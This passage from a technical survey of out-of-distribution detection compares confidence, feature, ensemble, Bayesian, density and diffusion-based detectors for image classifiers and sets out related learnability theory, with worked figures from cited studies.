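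In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) examine what happens when only one number in the input grows, for example because a hospital starts to record one laboratory value in a much smaller unit. They also consider ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. The theorem covers four measures of uncertainty: one minus the confidence, the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance between the networks, and the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network. As that number grows, all four approach fixed values, provided that V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up for each network. For a single network, if the number also affects each class's logit at a different rate, confidence in one class approaches 100%.

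For an ensemble, the fixed value can be high. Suppose one network becomes certain that an animal is a cat and another that it is a dog. Their average is 50% for each class, so the ensemble correctly signals high uncertainty. Ensembles can therefore still flag some distant inputs under the theorem, which establishes only that their uncertainty eventually stops changing with distance. The level at which it stops depends on how the networks happen to disagree.

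Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the theorem on artificial data with two input numbers. Most of their models stayed equally certain across large open areas stretching away from the training examples. In one network's plot, about 6.3% of the points violated the condition on V. An ensemble trained to make its members differ showed less of the problem, which fits the example of the cat and the dog. They left open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. Neither proof covers transformers, the usual design of language models and many recent image classifiers, because some of the steps in a transformer are not piecewise linear.

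### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Most unfamiliar images are not extreme in this sense. A photograph of a fox has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a dog. Li and colleagues, who argue that OOD detection methods answer the wrong questions, give an explanation that also covers these images. Confidence measures label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is correct. A detector needs to measure OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution. An input can be high in one kind of uncertainty and low in the other.

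A classifier can be uncertain about the label of a familiar input. It can reasonably assign 50% to each class for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, but a detector based on confidence will flag the photograph even if the training set contained many similar ones. ImageNet contains many images that show more than one of its classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Output scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Further training on ImageNet would not necessarily help, because the uncertainty about these labels is justified.

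An unfamiliar input can also have low label uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it clear pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, and its confidence was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. When they tested full-size ImageNet classifiers, every output score they tried performed close to chance at detecting photographs of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class.

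To find out how common this is, they tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD collections: objects from other classes, textures, and photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. The classifiers ranged from older convolutional networks to large vision transformers. With plain confidence, the average FPR@95 was 66.5%, so about two thirds of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar. The averages for energy, entropy and the largest logit were also above 60%.

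The reported result for text is even worse. A language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. The threshold also accepted 95% of the pairs that were familiar, so it did no better than flagging pairs at random. However, that collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting a pair does no harm if the model classifies it correctly. The ImageNet results are stronger evidence of a problem, because none of the classifier's possible answers is correct for images in the first of the three collections.

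### Features that the task did not require

Feature-based scores don't use the class probabilities, but they are prone to the same confusion because training rewards only features that help separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur, legs or eyes, all of which dogs have. Training didn't reward features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

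Output scores can't distinguish between inputs that have the same features, because the network computes its logits from those features. If an unfamiliar picture has the same features as a picture of a cat, it gets the same logits, and therefore the same confidence and energy scores.

A classifier with 1,000 classes needs a much richer set of features than one with only three. Li and colleagues measured how well those features could separate familiar images from OOD ones. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image, with the correct answer for each, and then tested it on new images from the same sources. It could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD collections. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these features, but the test shows only what a linear classifier can do, and a more flexible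 one might have separated some of the remaining images. Still, the linear classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same OOD collections it was tested on, which an ordinary detector doesn't have.

The Mahalanobis score fell well short of the oracle, so the features often contained useful information that the score did not use. A simplified calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose there is one class, whose features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs follow the same distribution, except that their average is shifted by five standard deviations in one direction. With two features, the squared distance averages 2 for familiar inputs and 27 for OOD inputs, and the AUROC is 0.999. With 2,048 features, as in ResNet-50, the averages are 2,048 and 2,073, but the squared distance for familiar inputs has a standard deviation of 64.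 The AUROC falls to about 0.61, although the shift is as large as before.

To test the effect of irrelevant directions, Li and colleagues used both familiar and OOD images to find the main directions in which the features vary. They then computed the Mahalanobis score with only the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across the four classifiers. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

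Developers can't do this unless they know what they want to detect. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen using images from other object classes made those images easier to detect but made textures and iNaturalist photographs harder to detect. So directions that work well in a developer's tests may work poorly on the inputs that turn up after deployment. Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies, including larger models and extra training data, and found that none removed the underlying mismatch.

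### What the error rates mean in use

If 100,000 inputs arrive and 1% are OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 60%, slightly better than the average for plain confidence on the 14 ImageNet classifiers, correctly flags 400 of the 1,000 OOD inputs. It also wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 familiar inputs, or about 12 false alarms for every OOD input it catches. Even a detector with an FPR@95 of 20% raises about six.

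| Inputs | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 familiar | 94,050 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 OOD | 600 | 400 |

The detector raises 5,350 alarms, of which 400, or 7.5%, are for OOD inputs. A person who checks every alarm will look at more than 13 inputs for each OOD one and will remove only 40% of the OOD inputs. The other 600 pass through and make up 0.63% of the accepted inputs, compared with 1% before the detector was added.

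Even if the detector caught all 1,000 OOD inputs at the same threshold, it would still raise 4,950 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real while it caught 400 OOD inputs, it could flag at most 400 of the 99,000 familiar inputs, which means accepting 99.6% of them. A threshold that lenient lets more OOD inputs through. If OOD inputs made up 10% of the total, the original detector would raise 4,500 false alarms and 4,000 real ones, so nearly half would be real.

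Checking false alarms can be useful. When the score is plain confidence, the familiar inputs it flags are the ones the classifier is least confident about. The classifier gets more of these wrong than usual, so a person who checks them will correct some mistakes.

### Near and far inputs

Averages across OOD collections also hide large differences. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark that most detection papers now use, separates near-OOD from far-OOD collections. Its far-OOD images differ from the training images in style or setting as well as in what they show. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the far-OOD images as handwritten digits, house numbers,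 textures and places.

The table gives the AUROC for some standard scores. The CIFAR results come from *AOE* (2026), a paper on training with outliers that uses plain confidence as a baseline. The ImageNet results come from *OpenOOD v1.5*. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits.

| Training images | Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
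| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet | Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ImageNet | ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 |

On ImageNet, detection is much better for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones, and ReAct improves far-OOD detection more. On CIFAR-100, plain confidence does slightly worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, so more obvious differences are not always easier to detect.

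Some newer detectors are close to perfect at rejecting images that are very different from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with written descriptions, and compares each image with the names of the known classes and with text unrelated to them. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the detector accepted no more than about one in 10,000 handwritten digits as familiar. A detector like this may be enough for a developer whose main worry is that someone will send scanned forms to an animal classifier.

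The same detector did much worse when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, it accepted 37.3% of CIFAR-100 images, and with the two reversed, it accepted 60.1%. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, it accepted 18.2% of textures but 60.9% of images from NINCO, a near-OOD collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Averaging the results for digits and CIFAR-100 would not describe the detector's performance on either.

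ImageNet's classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other images resemble them. According to Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the benchmark therefore sorts the ImageNet collections into near and far by how difficult they are to detect. So near-OOD images are harder to detect there partly by construction. The CIFAR split is based on image content, which makes the large differences on CIFAR more informative.

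Average detection performance has improved slowly. Park and colleagues compare 13 existing detectors with their own, which measures how sharply the energy score curves as the features change. Across four benchmarks, with near and far collections combined, the average AUROC is 0.844 for plain confidence, 0.854 for energy and 0.879 for their best version. In the decade since Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed confidence as a baseline, the average FPR@95 has fallen from 48.7% with that baseline to 40.1% with the best detector in the comparison.

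Part of the latest gain also depends on a setting that controls how far the detector adjusts for feature size. Almost complete adjustment works best on CIFAR-10, while mild adjustment works best on ImageNet. When Park and colleagues chose the setting automatically, using only familiar images, the same version averaged 0.862, about the same as ReAct, which dates from 2021. The Mahalanobis score is even more sensitive to the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.879 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on ImageNet.

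### When very different inputs go undetected

Standard benchmarks use classifiers trained on varied images, but many classifiers used in practice are trained on only one kind. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on narrow collections such as satellite images, playing cards and microscope images of colon tissue. They then tested the classifiers on images from unrelated collections that no person would confuse with the training data.

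Using plain confidence, the colon classifier accepted an average of 53.0% of images from eight unrelated collections as familiar. It accepted 96.1% of textures and 38.2% of handwritten digits, but only 3.3% of chest X-rays. The X-rays were the easiest to detect even though they are arguably the closest of the eight to the training data, since they are also medical images. How similar two kinds of image look to a person is evidently a poor guide to whether a classifier's confidence will separate them.

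Yang and colleagues explain the failures much as Li and colleagues explain the dogs. Every training image showed colon tissue, so a feature that distinguishes tissue from digits would not have helped the classifier tell tissue types apart. They prove that an ideally compressed representation, which keeps only what is needed to predict the class, contains no information about the kind of image. Real networks don't compress this completely. The Mahalanobis score, computed from the same colon classifier, accepted only 12.5% of the unrelated images, so the features still held much information that confidence did not reflect.

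The researchers also tested features from a different network, DINOv2, which had learned from a large and varied image collection without class labels. They did not train it further on colon tissue. They flagged an image if its DINOv2 features were far from those of the nearest training images. This detector accepted no more than 0.1% of the images from any of the eight collections, none of which showed tissue. It was the worst of the three detectors on types of colon tissue that the researchers had left out of training, accepting 67.4% of those images, compared with 59.1% for plain confidence and 40.8% for the Mahalanobis score.

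### Choosing a score

A developer therefore has to choose a detector without knowing which inputs it will receive. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on near, intermediate and far shifts. In convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit were among the best scores for near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. In vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a simplified description of the training features fits a new input. The paper also cites an experiment by Krumpl and colleagues on 56 versions of one ImageNet network, each trained with a different recipe. No detector was best for every version.

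Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would work for a new network from measurements of its features on training data alone. They fitted the predictions on one convolutional design and tested them on another, without using any OOD examples for the second. For each network, the method produced a shortlist of about eight scores. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single score used for every network.

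This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the shortlist because a developer would still have to pick one of the eight detectors. A random shortlist of the same size achieved more than half the improvement. The predictions beat random shortlists when both networks were convolutional, but did only about as well as random shortlists on 47 ImageNet models and on vision transformers. For such models, a developer still has no dependable way to choose a detector without examples of the inputs it should catch.

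## Extra training, ensembles and density models as remedies

Developers who have no examples of the unfamiliar inputs a detector will receive can train it on pictures of other things. They can also compare the outputs of several networks, use a larger network trained on more varied data, or model the inputs themselves instead of their labels. All of these remedies improve detection in some settings, but developers still have to guess what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

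### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of images that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σ log p(k | x′)]

Here x is a training image with label y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes, the sum runs over those classes, and λ sets the weight given to the outliers. The term in brackets is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. If the cat-dog classifier gives a fox a 99% probability of being a dog, the term is 2.31. The term falls to 0.69 if the classifier gives each class 50%. Training therefore lowers confidence on the outliers, and is intended to lower it on other unfamiliar images too.

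The researchers fine-tuned most of their trained classifiers with this loss for ten passes through the data. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. They then tested plain confidence as a detector on OOD collections that they had not used as outliers. The false alarms in the table are the familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD images, so this figure differs from FPR@95.

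| Training images | False alarms, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% → 9.5% | 0.893 → 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% → 38.5% | 0.731 → 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% → 14.0% | 0.649 → 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% → 28.2% | 0.665 → 0.906 |

These gains are much larger than those from any change of score. The outliers used in training did not have to look much like the test images. For example, training on ordinary photographs as outliers made a classifier of house numbers better at rejecting emojis.

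The outlier images used in training had to be realistic and varied. A classifier trained with noisy copies of images as outliers memorised the noise and detected new kinds of OOD image no better than it had without them. Images from a generative network helped a little, raising the CIFAR-10 AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while real web images raised it to 0.972. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with only CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers hardly improved, but 50,000 varied web images worked almost as well as the full collection.

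Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can make a model classify images less accurately, which detection scores don't measure. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, then tested both versions on corrupted images and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on these covariate shifts, and also reduced it on ordinary test images. Detection of new classes improved on most OOD collections, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

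How much accuracy the classifier loses probably depends on how it is trained. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, and they fine-tuned only briefly, whereas Li and colleagues trained with outliers for 100 passes. But gentler training would not remove the conflict between the two aims. If the outliers include cartoons of foxes and horses, the classifier can lower its training loss by making less confident predictions on cartoons in general, including cartoons of cats that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. A developer who uses outlier exposure should therefore measure accuracy on shifted images of the known classes as well as on the ordinary test set.

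### A "none of these" class

A classifier trained with outlier exposure can still output only "cat" or "dog". It seems more natural to add a third class, "anything else", and train the classifier to put the outliers there.

Li and colleagues tested this with a network trained to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra class for anything else. They trained the extra class on cups and skyscrapers, then tested the network on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It reliably assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since these resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers. A classifier learns the extra class from examples, like any other class, and nothing in its training makes it extend that class to everything that is not a keyboard or a porcupine.

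The experiment used only two outlier classes, so it clearly illustrates the problem but gives a poor estimate of how a broad extra class would perform. Hendrycks and colleagues used broad outlier collections and found that classifiers with an extra class still detected OOD images less well than classifiers trained to spread their confidence evenly on outliers. An extra class makes most sense when the developer knows what will turn up. For example, the operators of a wildlife camera can collect pictures of empty scenes, hikers and cars, but the developers of a self-driving car can't list every new kind of object it will encounter.

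### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain because the picture is ambiguous or because the training data did not settle how to label such a picture. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second, which is uncertainty about which model is right, epistemic uncertainty. Several networks together can separate the two, which a single network's confidence can't.

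The separation uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + mutual information

Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a cat beside a dog, and both give each class 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. The mutual information is the difference between these entropies, which is zero because the networks agree that the picture is ambiguous. Now suppose they classify a photograph of a fox, and one gives 100% to cat while the other gives 100% to dog. The average is again 50% each, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information therefore seems to provide what plain confidence lacks, because the average prediction's confidence is the same for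 both photographs.

An ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its parameters, called the posterior, which favours settings that fit the training data and a prior assumption. It predicts by averaging the outputs from many settings drawn from the posterior.

More training data leaves fewer parameter settings that fit. For a single parameter estimated from n independent measurements, the width of the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times narrower. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior would collapse to a point and the mutual information would be zero for every input. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be the quantity a detector needs, because a model trained to separate cats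 from dogs can still be shown a fox, however many cat and dog photographs it has seen. They placed a Bayesian final layer on top of fixed ImageNet features and trained it to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

That experiment is a favourable case for their argument, because a final layer with three classes has few parameters and a little data can determine them. In a full network, many changes to the parameters leave the predictions on the training data unchanged. The 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), builds a posterior by varying the parameters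 only in directions that, to a first approximation, do not affect predictions on the training data. If the prediction for a new input still changes, the training data did not determine it. The thesis reports that this method achieves state-of-the-art calibration and OOD detection for large models.

Each new training example rules out some of the ways a network could classify unfamiliar inputs. The networks in an ensemble can also agree on an unfamiliar input for a bad reason. If they all call a dog a cat because of its fur, the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, will be close to zero.

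Bayesian neural networks help most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on handwritten digits and tested whether the entropy of the networks' predictions could detect pictures of clothing. With 500 training images, the AUROC was 0.524 for an ordinary network and 0.831 for a Bayesian one. With 5,000 images, it was 0.793 and 0.942. Both networks improved with more data, unlike the final layer in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but the Bayesian network's advantage halved. Some of that advantage may reflect better learning, since with 500 images the Bayesian network also classified more accurately (92.6% against 84.2%).

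In Raina and Schmah's second experiment, the networks had already trained on ImageNet before learning CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images. The Bayesian version was barely better at detecting CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.834 against the ordinary network's 0.827. Mutual information, which in theory isolates the uncertainty relevant to OOD detection, did worse than the ordinary network's entropy on all four OOD collections, scoring 0.564 on textures compared with 0.959. Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of parameters to compute the Bayesian scores, which would be far too slow for many uses. Faster approximations exist, but Miani warns that the simplest ones have little or no advantage over an ordinary network.

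### Larger models and pretraining

A network trained on a large and varied collection learns features that its final task doesn't need. It may distinguish foxes from dogs even if the developer only wants to separate dogs from cats. Such training addresses the weakness of narrow classifiers more directly than an ensemble does. Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with ViT-G/14, the largest version of DINOv2. On photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, using plain confidence as the detection score gave an FPR@95 of 77.4% with the ResNet and 56.2% with DINOv2. Using the largest logit gave 80.4% and 44.8%, respectively.

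An error rate of 45% is still high, and better scores could remove only part of it. The researchers repeated their test with a linear classifier trained on labelled familiar and OOD images. Even with the features of ViT-G/14, this classifier ranked a random familiar image and a random OOD image in the wrong order more than 5% of the time. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse. The linear classifier's error fell very slowly as models grew.

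In a wider comparison of 54 models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted OOD detection fairly well up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that also supplied the OOD objects in the test. Their detection scores rose sharply, with almost no change in accuracy.

Pretraining on the objects that a benchmark treats as out-of-distribution contaminates the benchmark. A developer may not mind, since a model that has already seen foxes is useful if foxes turn up. But the score is then a poor measure of how well the model detects objects missing from the pretraining data, and few developers know exactly what a web-scale collection contains.

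### Density models

A classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, but doesn't have to learn p(x), how common each kind of input is. A density model learns p(x) from the training images without using their labels. It should give unfamiliar images a lower density than familiar ones, so a developer could refuse to classify any image whose density is below some threshold. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and it seems to address the problem directly.

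Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested density-based detection with Glow, a model that computes the density of an image exactly. They trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.389. The model therefore assigned the house numbers a much higher density than images of the kind it was trained on. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the density of a typical house number was around 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

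The same thing happened with two other designs of density model, and with other pairs of collections. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. But the effect did not occur in reverse when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. Averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference, because all five made the same mistake. Images with every pixel the same colour received the highest likelihoods.

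Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. Images of house numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that house numbers will get the higher density whatever the model's parameters. Consistent with this explanation, the density of images went up when the researchers made them greyer, which reduces the spread.

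### Typicality

A density model can rate blank images as the most likely and yet almost never generate one. A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, behaves the same way. Its density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it peaks at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so nearly every sample lies close to √3,072, or about 55, from the origin, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

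Members of a second collection with the same average and half the spread lie about 28 from the origin, where the density of the first distribution is 2^1,662 times higher than at 55. Samples from the first distribution still almost never land there, because a thin shell at half the radius has 2^3,071 times less volume, which far outweighs the higher density.

This suggests testing for typicality, which means flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. Such a test would easily catch the second collection, but it fails whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar densities.

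Li and colleagues point out that the choice of what counts as typical is also somewhat arbitrary. The origin is very atypical by distance but typical by the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every sample. The reverse is true of a point whose coordinates are all 1, because its distance is exactly √3,072 but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero.

### The likelihood ratio

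Deciding whether an input is OOD means comparing two explanations of it, and p(x) describes only one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with one-dimensional data. Familiar inputs follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). The ratio works out as exp(2x − 2), which rises steadily with x, so the best detector flags large values of x.

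| Input | Density of familiar inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| x = 0 | 0.399 | 0.14 |
| x = 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 |

A density threshold flags −3 before it flags 2. But if the familiar and OOD distributions are the only two sources, −3 almost certainly came from the familiar one, because it is even further from the OOD average. The ratio achieves an AUROC of 0.921, while the exact density of the familiar inputs achieves only 0.855. A badly wrong density model can do better than the correct one. If the model puts the centre of the familiar data at −10, its density falls as x rises over the whole relevant range, so it ranks inputs almost exactly as the ratio does.

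Density also depends on how one measures the input. If a change of scale stretches one region tenfold, the density there falls to a tenth, and inputs in that region can look unfamiliar. The ratio of two densities doesn't change, because both fall by the same factor.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that density alone is the best possible score if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, because the ratio of OOD density to in-distribution density then has a constant numerator. But uniformly distributed pixels are random noise, which a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive. Choosing the space in which to measure density therefore amounts to making an assumption about the OOD inputs, even if the developer never states it.

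In practice, researchers have to choose what goes on the top of the ratio. Some have used a second density model trained on general images, and others a standard image compressor, which corrects for the high density that models give simple pictures. Outlier exposure can serve a similar purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the density model PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, and it detected house numbers much less well than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.158. After they trained it to give outliers a lower density, the AUROC was 0.758. For CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC rose only from 0.524 to 0.685.

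### Bad estimates or the wrong objective

Researchers disagree about why density models fail. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to estimation error. Nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even after infinitely many samples. If that expectation is right, the true density of such an image is zero, and a perfect density model would detect every one. A change of scale would not alter this, because the density would still be zero.

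A model can make this error while being almost perfect by the usual measure, its average loss on held-out familiar images. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD images that never occur. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD images, it gives each of them a probability of 0.000001 and each familiar image 0.00000099, so it ranks every OOD image as more likely than every familiar one. Yet its loss rises by only about 0.01, from a starting value of 13.82. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the loss rises by only about 0.0001. A developer watching the held-out loss would have no reason to suspect a problem.

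Li and colleagues blame the objective, arguing that a detector needs a quantity other than the density of familiar inputs. They fitted a Gaussian to each class in the features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance step by step with a trivial one, and detection improved at every step. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that partly trained density models are at least as good at detection as fully trained ones, and mostly better.

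Zhang and colleagues had found such a case themselves. They treated one trained Glow model as the true distribution, so they knew its density exactly, and trained a second model on samples from it. The second model detected photographs of faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true density. They take this as a reason to doubt that the familiar and OOD distributions overlap in real data, because a wrong model can beat a perfect one by density only if the two distributions overlap.

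The assumption that the distributions don't overlap cannot be tested. It is plausible for house numbers and animals, but much less so for X-rays from two hospitals, since the same image could have come from either. If the distributions overlap, even a perfect density model can rank inputs badly, as in the example with N(0,1) and N(2,1). If they don't, the errors that matter are in regions without training data, and ordinary training barely penalises them. In both cases, fitting familiar data better does not guarantee better detection.

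### Diffusion-based detectors

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer another way to score an input. A detector adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The model should be best at reconstructing images similar to those it was trained on.

Some detectors flag an image as out-of-distribution when a diffusion model reconstructs it poorly, but these models often reconstruct unfamiliar images well. Li and colleagues tested a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It frequently reconstructed images from a texture collection accurately, though it had never trained on that collection, and so it did badly at detecting them. It did reasonably well at detecting nature photographs.

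Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove in *DUO* that even an ideal denoiser can have a lower average error on OOD images than on familiar ones. The OOD error minus the familiar error is the sum of two terms. The first is the extra error from using a denoiser suited to the wrong distribution, which is never negative. The second is how much harder the OOD images are to denoise than the familiar ones. If they are easier, this term is negative and can outweigh the first.

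An example with one number per image shows this. Suppose familiar inputs have variance 1, OOD inputs have variance 0.25, the noise has variance 1, and all averages are zero. The ideal denoiser for familiar inputs halves the noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.5 on familiar inputs but only 0.31 on OOD ones, so judging by error again makes the inputs with less spread look more familiar than the familiar ones.

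DUO therefore also measures how strongly the denoiser's internal features respond to small changes in the input. On 12 pairs of familiar and OOD collections, its average AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier detector, and it ran more than 30 times faster. It needs no OOD examples, but Javid and colleagues rotate and flip familiar images as stand-ins for them, and use the network layer that best separates these from the originals.

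Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the noisy and reconstructed images in several ways, including by pixels, texture and structure. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, their detector had an average AUROC of 0.740, against 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector. With CIFAR-10 it reached 0.826, slightly below the Mahalanobis score's 0.842. More distinctively, it can tell kinds of shift apart. After training on labelled examples of five kinds of OOD input for ImageNet, it identified the right kind 62.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% for a combination of ten standard scores. That could help a developer decide whether to clean up an image, discard it or retrain the model, if the new shift resembles one of the labelled kinds. The detector takes more computation than a standard score because it has to denoise each image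 at many noise levels.

Other recent work returns to density but measures it on features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood "is not inherently flawed" and that the problem comes from computing it in image space. When they used a diffusion model to estimate the density of a pretrained network's features, detection was on par with the best existing methods. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models* reports a similar result. Features discard much of the pixel detail that made house numbers and blank images look likely, but they can also discard information a detector needs, as the overlapping features for cats and dogs showed.

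## What can be proved about detecting unfamiliar inputs

How well each remedy tested so far works depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are. This may be because researchers have not yet found the right method, or because no method could do better. Learning theorists have proved that no detector trained only on ID inputs can handle every kind of OOD input, but they have also found conditions under which detection is possible.

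### The formal problem

As before, a share α of the inputs met in use comes from an unknown OOD distribution, D_out, and the rest from the training distribution, D_in. A learning algorithm gets a sample from D_in and must produce a rule that accepts or rejects each new input. The rule's risk is its overall error rate:

risk = (1 − α) · (share of ID inputs rejected) + α · (share of OOD inputs accepted)

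Theorists then fix a family of pairs (D_in, D_out) that might occur. The algorithm can use knowledge of the family but is not given the actual pair. Detection is learnable for a family if a single algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable risk on every pair in it, given enough training examples.

Ordinary classification has a guarantee that holds for every distribution. If the available rules are not too complex, enough labelled examples will identify a nearly optimal one. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether OOD detection has a comparable guarantee.

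### Overlapping distributions

They proved that it does not. One obstacle is overlap, which means that some inputs could come from either distribution. A sample from D_in carries no information about α, so the algorithm has to find a rule that is nearly optimal for every α at once. Such a rule can exist only if, for every α,

lowest risk = (1 − α) · (lowest possible ID error) + α · (lowest possible OOD error)

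The right-hand side is zero if the available rules include accepting everything, which makes no ID errors, and rejecting everything, which makes no OOD errors. But when the distributions overlap, any single rule gets some of the shared inputs wrong, so the left-hand side is above zero.

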